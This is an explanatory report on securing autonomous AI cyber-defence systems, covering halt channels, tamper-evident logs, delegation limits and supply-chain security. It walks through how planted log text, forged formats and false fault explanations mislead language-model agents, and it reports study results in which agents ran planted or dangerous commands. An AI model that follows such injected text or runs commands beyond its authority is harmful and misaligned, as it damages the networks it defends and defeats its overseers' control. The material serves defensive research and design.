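A cap on the number of devices does not protect small groups on its own. Twenty laptops are 0.4% of 5,000 but 80% of a branch office with 25, where a 10% cap would allow only two. A single action can also affect many people. Blocking a web domain can affect every member of staff, so the cap for that action should count the people affected.

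The same cap slows the response when ransomware really has infected 500 laptops. The system isolates 20 and leaves 480 connected. At 20 an hour, it would isolate the last of them 24 hours after the first, even if staff renewed every isolation. An attacker who knows about the cap could also use it up by staging false alarms on 20 unimportant laptops before attacking the rest.

Raising the cap to 500 would solve this problem but make every faulty rule 25 times as damaging. The organisation can instead write an escalation rule in advance. The rule could apply, for example, when at least 30 laptops show signs of ransomware within ten minutes and a second source that those laptops cannot alter supports the alarm. That source could be the file server's record of which laptops are overwriting files. The gate would then lift both caps for laptops that appear in both sources and isolate them in batches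 of 50 every two minutes, up to 500 in total. It would alert a person immediately, and anyone with authority to halt the system could stop it between batches. Isolating protected machines would still need a person's approval.

| Arrangement | Faulty rule matching 5,000 healthy laptops, halted after 45 minutes | Ransomware on 500 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5,000 isolated | All isolated within minutes |
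| 20 an hour | 20 isolated | 20 isolated in the first hour, the last after 24 hours |
| 20 an hour, with the escalation rule | 20 isolated, because the file server shows nothing unusual | Last batch starts 18 minutes after escalation begins |

Eighteen minutes is still slow compared with the fastest attacks, and an attacker may deceive both sources. If an attacker does deceive both, a person who halts the system five minutes after escalation begins limits the damage to 170 laptops (the first 20 plus three batches). The organisation should choose the batch size and the pause based on how many wrong isolations it could tolerate before someone intervenes.

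### Execution, verification and rollback

When the gate allows a request, it signs the exact action, the laptop's permanent identifier, a serial number and an expiry time. The proxy checks all four before carrying out the request. It therefore rejects the request if an agent has replaced host 42 with host 24 after approval, or if an intruder resends yesterday's command. The gate signs a permanent identifier because network addresses are reassigned, and the address that host 42 had at 14:02 may belong to another laptop by 14:10. These checks ensure only that the proxy does what the gate allowed. If the gate wrongly allows an action, the proxy still carries it out.

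Other software must then verify the isolation without relying on the agent's report. A nearby machine should fail to reach host 42, the security console should still reach it, and the services that staff depend on should still respond. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several independent monitors that compare agents' reports with system logs. If the nearby machine can still reach host 42, the system should alert a person rather than try something more drastic by itself. Verification catches failed commands and unexpected side effects, but it cannot establish that the laptop was infected or that the intruder has not already left it.

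Rollback limits how long a mistake lasts. Kang and colleagues would require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. The playbook for each rollback must specify the conditions required before and after it, the systems and privileges it depends on, the order of recovery and how to confirm success. They would measure the time from the start of the rollback to the return to a safe state. If a rehearsal failed or took too long, the system would lose its authority to act alone until it passed a new test. For high-impact actions, they would also require a documented fallback that carries as little risk as possible.

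A rehearsal should start from the state a real mistake would leave behind. In 2010, McAfee could not send its correction to machines that its faulty update had disconnected. Staff therefore need to be able to reconnect the laptop, host 42, while it is off the network, through a channel that isolation leaves open. They also need to be able to use that channel if the defence system has suspended their ordinary accounts.

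An intruder can exploit a rollback that is too easy. If the agent may reconnect host 42 whenever it judges the laptop clean, an attacker who can mislead the agent can get back in. If the isolation expires automatically after an hour, the intruder only has to wait. The console could prompt an analyst to decide on renewal ten minutes before an isolation expires. The organisation should decide in advance, for each type of machine, whether to accept a longer outage or a possible reinfection if nobody answers. For an ordinary laptop with no further signs of attack, reconnection is usually reasonable.

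### Halting the system

A halt stops the system and withdraws its authority through a channel that the system does not control. Ending the agent's process is not enough, because commands may be waiting in a queue and the agent's credentials may still work. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, as the NCSC puts it. Turner reports that this may require cutting the agent's network access and its link to the servers that run the model.

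A sensible halt closes the gate first so that it refuses every request, then empties the queue, revokes the credentials, cuts the connections and finally stops the process. Some credentials remain valid until they expire, so a credential with a 15-minute lifetime may leave the system with part of its authority for up to 15 minutes after the halt. This is another reason to keep credential lifetimes short.

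Kang and colleagues require the halt to have at least two independent channels and to reduce the agent's authority without opening new routes for an attacker. The first channel could be a control on the SOC's console that closes the gate. The second could be a firewall rule, applied by a network engineer from a different computer and account, that cuts the proxy off from every machine it controls.

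Two channels help only if they fail for different reasons. If each fails 5% of the time independently, both fail together 0.25% of the time. But if both depend on a login system that is unavailable 3% of the time, the halt fails at least 3% of the time. A defence system that wrongly revoked every login would cause this failure by locking out the people trying to halt it. At least one channel therefore needs an emergency ("break-glass") account that the defence system cannot disable. Staff should rehearse each channel while the other is disconnected.

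The organisation also has to decide what state the halt leaves the network in. Lifting every containment at once could release real ransomware, but keeping every machine offline could prolong the outage that led to the halt. The safest starting point is for the system to take no new actions and for existing containment to stay until someone reviews it or it expires. Analysts can then reconnect the machines that the suspect rule isolated and that show no other sign of attack, and renew the isolation of those with confirmed infections. Antivirus software, fixed blocks on known malicious domains and the analysts' own tools should continue to run, on accounts separate from the agent's. The agent can continue to read telemetry and advise unless someone suspects that an attacker controls it.

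An attacker may want to provoke a halt because it removes a defence. An intruder could rename harmless files on 20 laptops, wait for staff to conclude that the system has malfunctioned and halt it, and then start the ransomware.

Staff can reduce this danger by halting only the suspect rule or type of action. When a faulty rule has used up the cap, such a halt loses little protection, because the system already needs approval to isolate an infected laptop during that hour. A full halt should automatically call in more analysts and tighten simple protections, such as by requiring a second proof of identity at every login. One person should be able to order a halt, since waiting for a second could prolong the damage, but restarting the system should require two people.

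### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

After an incident, investigators need the log to find out why the system isolated host 42, and an attacker who controlled the agent would want to alter it. The agent should therefore have no permission to write to the log. The gate and the proxy write their own entries, and a collector between the agent and the model records the text they exchange. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel to the log, such as a data diode, which physically prevents data from travelling back.

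Kang and colleagues propose recording the alerts the agent received, its model and policy versions, its scores, the actions it considered, the commands it issued and any human override. By default, a system passes the evidence part of their audit if at least 95% of the required records are available. A system could still pass if the missing records included the command that caused an outage, so an auditor should also name some records that must never be missing.

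These restrictions do not stop an intruder with an administrator's login from editing the log later. Chained hashes can reveal such edits. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a chained log, each fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

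h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>n</sub>),

where r<sub>n</sub> is the nth record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Suppose record 17 shows that the gate allowed the isolation of host 42 automatically, and someone edits it to show that an analyst approved it. The edited text no longer produces the stored fingerprint h<sub>17</sub>. If the intruder replaces h<sub>17</sub> as well, h<sub>18</sub> no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h<sub>17</sub>.

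An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate every fingerprint from record 17 onwards. To expose this, the server can send its latest fingerprint every minute to a system that different people control. If the outside copy of h<sub>400</sub> differs from the one in the log, an auditor knows that someone has changed record 400 or an earlier one. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the newest records, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. Changes to records written since the last copy can still escape notice.

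Chaining reveals tampering but cannot restore the original text, so the organisation also needs a second copy of the log. Chaining cannot reveal a record that was false from the start, for example because an attacker controlled the gate.

### Systems of several agents

Larger systems divide the work among several agents, so they can separate access to evidence from the power to act. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator". For host 42, the reader could search logs and emails but take no action. The orchestrator would plan the response without holding any credentials for the security tools, and the actuator would submit the isolation request to the gate without reading any emails. Instructions planted in an email by an attacker would then first reach the reader, which cannot isolate anything.

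The orchestrator passes authority to the actuator through a delegation, which should be narrow and should expire. For example, a playbook that the SOC's manager approved may let the orchestrator request the isolation of staff laptops until 15:00. The orchestrator lets the actuator request the isolation of host 42 until 14:10. The gate checks the whole chain of grants, and each delegation has to satisfy two conditions:

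rights(recipient) ⊆ rights(giver) and expiry(recipient) ≤ expiry(giver).

The gate refuses a request for host 43, or one for host 42 at 14:11. The joint guidance recommends recording these chains so investigators can trace an action back to the person who authorised it. It also recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, because some agents can start others. The caps have to cover the whole system for the same reason. Ten agents each allowed 20 isolations an hour could isolate 200 machines an hour between them.

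Giving agents separate roles does not stop false information from spreading between them. If the reader wrongly reports that host 42 is infected, the orchestrator may accept the report, and the actuator will then send a properly authorised request. In a hypothetical case from the joint guidance, other agents come to trust a procurement agent, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. A gate for multi-agent systems should therefore require a reference to the original log entry and retrieve the entry directly, instead of accepting another agent's summary.

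No agent should be able to change its own privileges, directly or through another agent. This is harder to ensure in cyber defence than elsewhere, because disabling accounts and changing security policy are part of the work. An agent with those powers could disable the emergency account or remove a server from the protected list. The gate should therefore block any action against the system's own accounts, the halt channels, the log, the inventory, the change calendar or the gate itself. Software may automatically reduce the permissions of an agent whose behaviour looks abnormal, but only people may extend them, at the time or through a rule they wrote in advance, such as the one for ransomware.

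## Protecting the system from evidence that attackers write

A policy gate can take its facts from the organisation's own inventory, but the model that proposes an action still has to read telemetry, some of which attackers write. A web server records the address each visitor requests, a login server records every username tried, and a mail server stores the full text of a phishing email. Attackers choose the text of their own requests, login attempts and emails, so a language model that reads these records also reads what the attackers wrote.

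Attackers who use prompt injection against other AI agents usually have to plant text in a web page or document and hope that an agent retrieves it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivery takes no extra effort in a SOC, because defenders log attacks by design. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to mislead whoever investigates it. The system cannot protect itself by refusing to read suspicious material, because it has to read that material to investigate attacks.

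Attackers may plant evidence to make the system ignore an attack, for example by making data theft look like an approved backup. They may also plant it to make the system contain something legitimate, such as a payment server, so that the containment itself does the damage. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because a system that acts on slight evidence is hard to trick into ignoring an attack but easy to trick into disrupting a legitimate service.

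### Provoked containment without a language model

Attackers can also deliberately trigger fixed rules. Suppose a firewall blocks any internet address that sends it a known attack packet. Because the sender writes the source address on each packet, an attacker can forge a customer's address and make the firewall block that customer. Network Computing described this danger in early blocking products, using the example of forged packets from every address that the internet provider AOL owned. ArchWiki, a community manual for a version of Linux, gives a similar warning about the blocking tool Fail2ban and tells users to exempt their own address.

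Forgery works best with connectionless traffic, in which a single packet is enough to trigger the rule. To open an ordinary web connection, the sender has to answer a reply sent to the stated address, which a forger normally doesn't receive. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* therefore advises against blocking addresses in response to connectionless traffic. It also recommends dropping only the offending packet where possible and keeping any block short.

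Account lockout has the same weakness. If a rule locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of this attack as high. An intruder could lock out the SOC's administrators just before a break-in. Slowing repeated login attempts gives the attacker much less to exploit.

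Automatic deletion can do more lasting damage. Bar and Cohen (2023) showed in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* that outsiders could make Microsoft Defender and a Kaspersky product delete legitimate logs and databases, because the products reacted to stored data that matched a malware signature. Several competing products that used machine learning were not vulnerable. Microsoft closed some of the routes in April 2023, but others still worked. According to TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases*, Microsoft partly acknowledged the researchers' later findings but decided not to pursue them.

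In each case the rule worked as written, but a stranger could supply all the evidence it required. Learned systems can share this weakness. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent defended a realistic test network with a lower total penalty than a hand-written policy. The agent was still far from practical use, mainly because of its sensitivity to false alerts, which an attacker could cause on purpose.

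### Text planted in logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text misleads a language model that assists analysts. They tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks, with 120 malicious log entries in each. The tasks were to classify an entry, summarise it and recommend a response. The planted text succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left the malicious activity out of its summary, played it down or advised doing nothing.

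Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, and text disguised as encoded data failed in every task. False claims of authority and imitations of the log's own format worked much better, as fake advisories and forged log entries had in OpenSec. The last column of the table below covers only these two kinds of attack and is calculated from the published rates.

| Defence | Average success, all four kinds | Average success, false authority and imitated format |
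|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Marking and a restricted set of answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Restricting the answers gave the lowest overall average only because it stopped nearly all the crude commands. Against text a competent attacker would use, it did no better than the filter, and both let through more than a fifth of the attacks. An organisation that tests its system only with crude commands will therefore overestimate how safe the system is.

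Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Without defences, attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time on average, against 21% for each of the other two tasks. Imitated formatting misled the undefended model in 96% of summaries, and in 38% when the model had to use fixed wording. Most of the misleading summaries omitted the attack or played it down, and few called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for wrong verdicts would have missed most of them. A reviewer who sees only such a summary cannot tell that anything is missing, which is another reason to show the original log entry.

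The study tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that is old by late 2026, on logs that the researchers generated with a program. Individual rates are uncertain by about 7 to 9 percentage points. Current models may do much better, but the model in the study could only give advice, so the results don't cover the added danger from systems that can also take action.

### LogJack: agents that can run commands

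In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as cloud-repair agents, which read logs and error reports and run commands to fix faults. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud records and ran each one five times, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted every command before it could do harm.

| Model | Ran the planted command | 95% interval | Ran any dangerous command | Recognised an injection |
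|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% | 19.4% | 72% |

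The intervals treat all 160 trials as independent, although each attack appears five times. If the repeats added no information, the upper limit for Sonnet 4.6 would rise from 2.3% to about 11%.

Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence that planted text influenced Opus 4.6 is weaker, because that model ran dangerous commands in 18% of the trials with harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and then ran the rest.

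Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything cut the rate at which seven of them ran the planted command to 1.9% or less, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. An organisation that wants an advisory system should therefore give this instruction and also remove the tools.

Commercial and open-source filters offered almost no protection. Three each caught at most one of the 32 attacks, and a fourth did not inspect the results of tool calls at all. The filters recognised the same attacks without the surrounding log text, so ordinary log formatting was enough to hide them. Shah's agents could run any command, so the results are an upper limit for products with narrower tools. Newer models have superseded most of those tested.

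An attacker may be able to mislead an AI agent with a false explanation instead of a planted command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) used only the public interfaces of three test applications to plant false explanations of a fault, each with a plausible but harmful repair. Repair agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 proposed the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. Standard prompt injections all failed in the set-up where the false explanations had worked best. An agent looking for the cause of a fault is unlikely to treat a proposed cause as an attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect the technique to work against AI-run security operations centres too, though they did not test one.

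### What each defence guarantees

Average success rates depend on the model and the attacker's skill, so an organisation can rely more on a defence that rules out an outcome whatever the model does.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Marking data as untrusted | Nothing, because the model may follow it anyway | Persuasive text |
| Filtering | Listed patterns do not reach the model | New wording |
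| Replacing attacker-written fields with neutral labels | Text in the known fields does not reach the model | Fields that nobody identified |
| Restricting outputs | The answer comes from a fixed list | A wrong choice from the list |
| Requiring independent evidence | One false source cannot trigger containment | An attacker who deceives every required source |
| Tracking the origin of information | Untrusted text cannot authorise an action | Wrong labels, model errors and staged events |

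Marking evidence may even help an attacker if the model interprets the marks. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) reports that, during the exercise's development, models were less likely to take any containment action when items lacked realistic details of their origin. Forged details might therefore make a model more willing to act. Software outside the model should assign the marks and enforce their consequences.

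Pasquini and colleagues' software finds where outsiders' text enters the telemetry and replaces each value with a label such as "user 12", always using the same label for the same value. This stopped every attack they repeated, with no meaningful loss of performance. However, the method relies on the agent rarely needing users' text, as is the case when repairing an application. In security work, that text may be the evidence, as when a web address contains an attack on a database. A fixed detector could read the original text and pass the agent only a category, such as "database attack". An attacker could still cause the detector to choose the wrong category, but could not send the agent a persuasive paragraph.

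An autonomous system should need evidence to dismiss an alert as well as to contain a threat. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack, and every existing approach it tested missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from the attack. A design that challenged each proposed decision and required stronger evidence before dismissing an alert missed 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of alerts to analysts. The test measured ordinary investigative mistakes, but the same requirement would make it harder for attackers to get an alert dismissed by planting text.

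*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that must complete certain investigative steps before any disruptive containment action. The system raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless traffic in a recorded dataset, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. However, recorded traffic cannot adapt to a defence as an attacker would. The required steps ensure only that the agent looks for evidence, so the rule must also specify what the evidence has to show and who could have written it.

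### PRUDENTIA: untrusted data cannot authorise an action

PRUDENTIA is a design for AI agents that tracks where information comes from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how it gives every piece of data a label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted, which they write as

U ⊔ T = U.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential action only if the agent decided on it using trusted information alone, and otherwise asks a person.

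Once an agent reads an untrusted email, its later consequential actions need approval. To limit these approvals, the software hides untrusted text from the planning model and gives it only a name, such as "email 7". The planner can pass the name to a separate model that has no power to act, and that model can extract a detail without exposing the planner to the text. If the planner has to read the email itself, it can either open it and trigger the approval requirement, or request that a person endorse the email as trusted. A person who endorses an email that lists ten jobs doesn't have to approve each job separately.

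Kolluri and colleagues compared PRUDENTIA with a basic agent that asked for approval before every consequential action. The tasks came from the AgentDojo benchmark and involved banking, messaging, travel and office work. The approval columns give the average number of approvals across all the tasks the agent completed in a run.

| Model | Tasks completed, basic agent | Tasks completed, PRUDENTIA | Approvals, basic agent | Approvals, PRUDENTIA | Completed without any approval, PRUDENTIA |
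|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 61.4% | 59.4 | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 69.8% | 48.2 | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 73.2% | 48.6 | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 80.0% | 52.0 | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate by about 11 percentage points. The three reasoning models worked better under the restrictions and completed more tasks with PRUDENTIA than with the basic agent. Without anyone available to approve actions, even GPT-5's completion rate fell from 80.0% to 72.7%. PRUDENTIA also used more computing. With GPT-4o, a task cost roughly four to ten times as much as with labels alone, although the average stayed below seven cents.

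On a second benchmark, WASP, attackers planted text on simulated websites. They diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, and the agent could do both without reading untrusted text. A defence agent usually has to read such text to decide what to do, so PRUDENTIA could need many more approvals and leave many more tasks unfinished in a SOC, where nobody has yet measured either.

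The guarantee assumes correct labels and trustworthy tools, and it does not cover a model that misinterprets trusted data. It also assumes that a person will refuse a malicious request, but analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted more than half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. Labels protect against false text but not against real events that an intruder stages, such as renaming many files.

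### A planted alert and two sources

Suppose an attacker wants to take an administrator's laptop, host 17, off the network just before a break-in. From outside, the attacker gets text into the public website's log that falsely links host 17 to an intrusion. The agent reads the entry, believes it and asks the policy gate to isolate the laptop. In this illustrative design, the gate requires evidence from two sources and retrieves both itself:

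- the laptop's security sensor must show an unknown program running;
- the network switches must show the same laptop connecting to many other machines.

The website's log counts as neither, because anyone on the internet can write to it. The sensor and the switches show nothing unusual, so the gate blocks the action and sends the case to an analyst. The planted text takes up a few minutes of the analyst's time, but the laptop stays online.

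A more capable attacker might control another office computer and forge host 17's network address, so the switches must identify a machine by its physical connection or a cryptographic certificate, not by the address on its traffic. The attacker might instead trick the administrator into visiting a malicious website. The sensor and the switches would then both record the same real connection, which the attacker caused. The rule therefore requires both an unknown program and connections to many machines, which are much harder to produce without controlling the laptop.

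An intruder who does control host 17 can prevent automatic isolation by silencing the sensor, which removes one of the two sources. The gate should treat a silent sensor as a warning. If the switches still show suspicious connections, the gate can slow the laptop's traffic and call an analyst.

A system that requires two sources to agree also misses more attacks. If each source independently reveals 90% of real attacks, both will reveal the same attack 81% of the time, and at least one will reveal it 99% of the time. The organisation can isolate automatically when both sources agree and send the 18% of attacks that only one reveals to a person. An attacker then has to deceive both sources to trigger an automatic isolation, and suppress both to go unnoticed.

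### Teaching the system to accept bad behaviour

Many detectors learn what is normal and raise an alarm when behaviour departs from it. An attacker with patience can change what they learn. Suppose a laptop normally uploads 100 megabytes a day, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's upload exceeds 1.5 times the baseline b. Each night it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards that day's upload x:

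b<sub>new</sub> = 0.9b + 0.1x.

If an intruder keeps uploads at 1.4 times the baseline, the baseline grows by 4% a day without triggering an alarm. After 59 days it has grown tenfold, and the intruder can upload 1.4 gigabytes a day unnoticed.

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) warned that attackers would target the decision-making of learned defenders as soon as anyone deployed them, and demonstrated the risk in a simulated network. Pasquini and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind assumed an intruder who already had high privileges. Slow theft from one laptop doesn't require high privileges, because the intruder only has to use the laptop. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studies how detectors respond to gradual change in simulated robots, but its results may not apply to networks.

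If the detector also raises an alarm whenever the baseline is double its value of 90 days earlier, it catches this intruder on day 18. A slower intruder could stay just below that limit and still raise the baseline almost sixteenfold in a year, so the organisation also needs a fixed ceiling that only a person can change. Both checks will cause false alarms after legitimate changes, such as installing new backup software, so a person has to confirm those changes.

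A system can also learn the wrong lesson from analysts' decisions. An attacker can set off the same harmless-looking alarm every night until analysts routinely close it, and a system that learns from those closures will start closing it as well. Similarly, an agent may save a note to its memory that a certain program is approved, based on text an attacker planted. Under PRUDENTIA's labelling rule, such a note would stay untrusted however long the agent kept it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records of long runs store labels and hashes with pointers to the original data, since storing all the content is expensive. Staff who discover planted evidence can use these records to find the notes and baselines that the system derived from it and restore versions from before the attack.

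## Securing the whole product, not only the model

Policy gates and independent evidence limit the harm that a mistaken or misled model can do, but they do not help if an intruder takes over the gate or the maker releases an update that crashes the machines the product protects. CrowdStrike released such an update in July 2024, and the fault did not involve its AI models.

### Nine parts, and a failure of each

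An autonomous defence product has many parts besides the model. Each failure in the table below could happen even if the model never made a mistake.

| Part | What it does | A failure that a better model would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Proposes actions | The file contains hidden code, which runs when the software loads it |
| Prompts | Give the model its standing instructions | An intruder edits the stored text so that the model ignores one server |
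| Sensors | Record activity on each machine | Malware with administrator rights switches a sensor off |
| Parsers | Convert raw logs into a common format | A malformed log entry crashes the parser, and alerts stop arriving |
| Connectors | Link the product to firewalls and login systems | A supplier's library sends the firewall's password to a thief |
| Update channel | Delivers new rules and software | A faulty file reaches every customer at once |
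| Console | Lets staff approve, configure and halt | An outsider logs in with the factory password |
| Cloud service | Runs the model and stores telemetry | The service goes down, and nobody analyses what the sensors record |
| Stored credentials | Authorise containment | An intruder copies a key and isolates machines without involving the model |

Attackers have good reason to target the parts of a defence product outside the model. The product needs extensive rights on nearly every machine to stop malware, and it must be able to disconnect computers and disable accounts to contain an attack. An intruder who controls its console gains those powers over the whole network without breaking into the machines one by one. Stolen credentials are almost as useful. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that a thief using an agent's key can avoid the limits on the agent's behaviour, and that detectors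 tuned to normal behaviour may not notice the impostor.

The product's maker is an even bigger target, because its update channel reaches every customer. In 2020, attackers hid a back door in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The update had a valid SolarWinds signature because the attackers had altered the software before the company signed it.

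### CISA's principles, and its claim that AI is no exception

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023. In guidance updated that October, CISA (2023) and its partners set out three principles for software makers, including makers of AI systems: take ownership of customers' security outcomes, embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and lead from the top. Under the first principle, a maker whose customers keep using the console's default password should remove that password rather than add a warning to the manual. The second implies publishing flaws, including those the maker finds itself. The third makes executives responsible for security, because they control the budget and the release date. A month later, CISA (2023) and Britain's NCSC published guidelines for developing secure AI systems, which 23 cybersecurity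 organisations endorsed.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring give CISA's reason for treating AI like other software. They accept that AI has its own weaknesses, such as inputs crafted to make a model misclassify them. But an attacker can also change a model's output by breaking into the system around it, using well-established methods. Lai and Spring conclude that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

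Ordinary flaws are often easier to exploit than the model. An intruder who wants to keep an infected laptop online could write a misleading log entry that might lead the model to leave it connected. Logging in to an unpatched console and closing the alert is more reliable and takes no knowledge of AI.

However, their order of priorities fits language-model agents less well. A programmer can fix a parser that crashes on a malformed entry, but nobody has an equally dependable fix for a model that accepts a false entry as true. Makers of these products therefore have to work on both problems at once. ASD's ACSC and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" but consider agents harder to secure than traditional systems, because a compromised component can affect every later step.

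### What the principles mean for a defence product

**Threat modelling** means working out, before writing the code, who could attack each part and what would happen if they did. For every part in the table, the maker can ask who can write to it, what it can do to a customer's network and what happens if it stops. A single dishonest engineer might be able to write to the update channel, for example, so the maker could require two people to approve each release. The channel can change software on every customer's machines, so each release should go to a few machines first. If the channel stops, customers keep old rules without knowing it, and an attacker may block the channel for that reason, so the product should warn staff when its rules are out of date.

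**Memory-safe code** prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for its data. Languages such as Rust enforce this, while C and C++ leave much of the checking to the programmer. Parsers are a sensible place to start because they process text that attackers write. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary commitment for makers of business software, suggests writing new products in memory-safe languages and converting old code in order of priority. Lai and Spring would apply the same care to software that opens model files, which should also block any code hidden inside them.

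**Safe defaults** limit what a product may do, as well as how it is configured. A newly installed product should take no containment action until the customer has listed the machines and actions it may handle. It should also have no default password, which CISA defines as one shared by every copy of a product. The maker can give each copy its own random password, or a setup password that stops working after installation. CISA also suggests switching on multi-factor authentication by default, or at least displaying reminders until the customer switches it on.

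**Logs** belong in the basic version of the product. The pledge's examples include records of configuration changes, sign-ins and access to business data, which a cloud provider might keep for six months at no extra charge. In a defence product, the most important entries may be those showing who removed a server from the protected list. If such records cost extra, a customer may find after a break-in that none were kept.

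**Vulnerability disclosure** gives outsiders a safe way to report flaws. Under the pledge, a maker authorises the public to test its products, promises not to sue people who follow its policy in good faith, provides a reporting channel and allows eventual publication. It also promptly lists serious flaws in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities if customers must patch them or attackers are exploiting them. CISA cautions buyers against treating many entries as a bad sign, since a maker that looks harder for flaws will report more. In July 2026, CISA and the American NSA issued further guidance on disclosure programmes with partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

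**Bills of materials** list the components of a product so that customers know what they are running. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a common log-parsing library, a customer with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can search it for the library's name and version in minutes instead of waiting for each vendor to reply. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists models, training data and prompts. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to use such documents to keep track of third-party services and hosting as well. A bill of materials does not establish that the components are safe, and it goes out of date if the vendor changes a hosted model without issuing a new one.

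### Whether the campaign changed what makers do

CISA's Secure by Design initiative continues, but with less support. Its leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 amid cuts at the agency. About 300 companies had signed the pledge by then, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by a security company, reports 367 signatories in mid-2026.

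CISA still makes the argument. In September 2026 it called on makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). In October, while still recovering from major workforce cuts, it published a new strategic plan (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Lord and Zabierek have since founded their own software safety organisation to develop the work further (DiMolfetta, November 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

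Evidence that the pledge changed products is weak. Cybersecurity Dive called recruiting more than 250 signers the programme's biggest accomplishment, but signing only shows that a company promised to act. Signers choose how to meet each goal and may start with a few products. CISA neither enforces nor verifies the pledge, and its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists companies' own accounts without endorsing them. Even an accurate account doesn't show whether the company would have made the same improvements without the pledge. A better test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign.

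None of the pledge's seven goals requires a maker to release its own updates gradually. The goals cover multi-factor authentication, default passwords, classes of vulnerability, patches, disclosure policies, CVE entries and evidence of intrusions. The patching goal encourages automatic installation, which protects customers from old flaws but also delivers any new flaws faster.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

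CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out pattern-matching rules, called "Rapid Response Content", to keep up with new attack methods. CrowdStrike regarded these rules as data, not code, and did not release them in stages.

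CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, released that February. This version could detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. A definition file specified 21 inputs for the rules that detect these attacks, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule released in that time had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases used the same wildcard.

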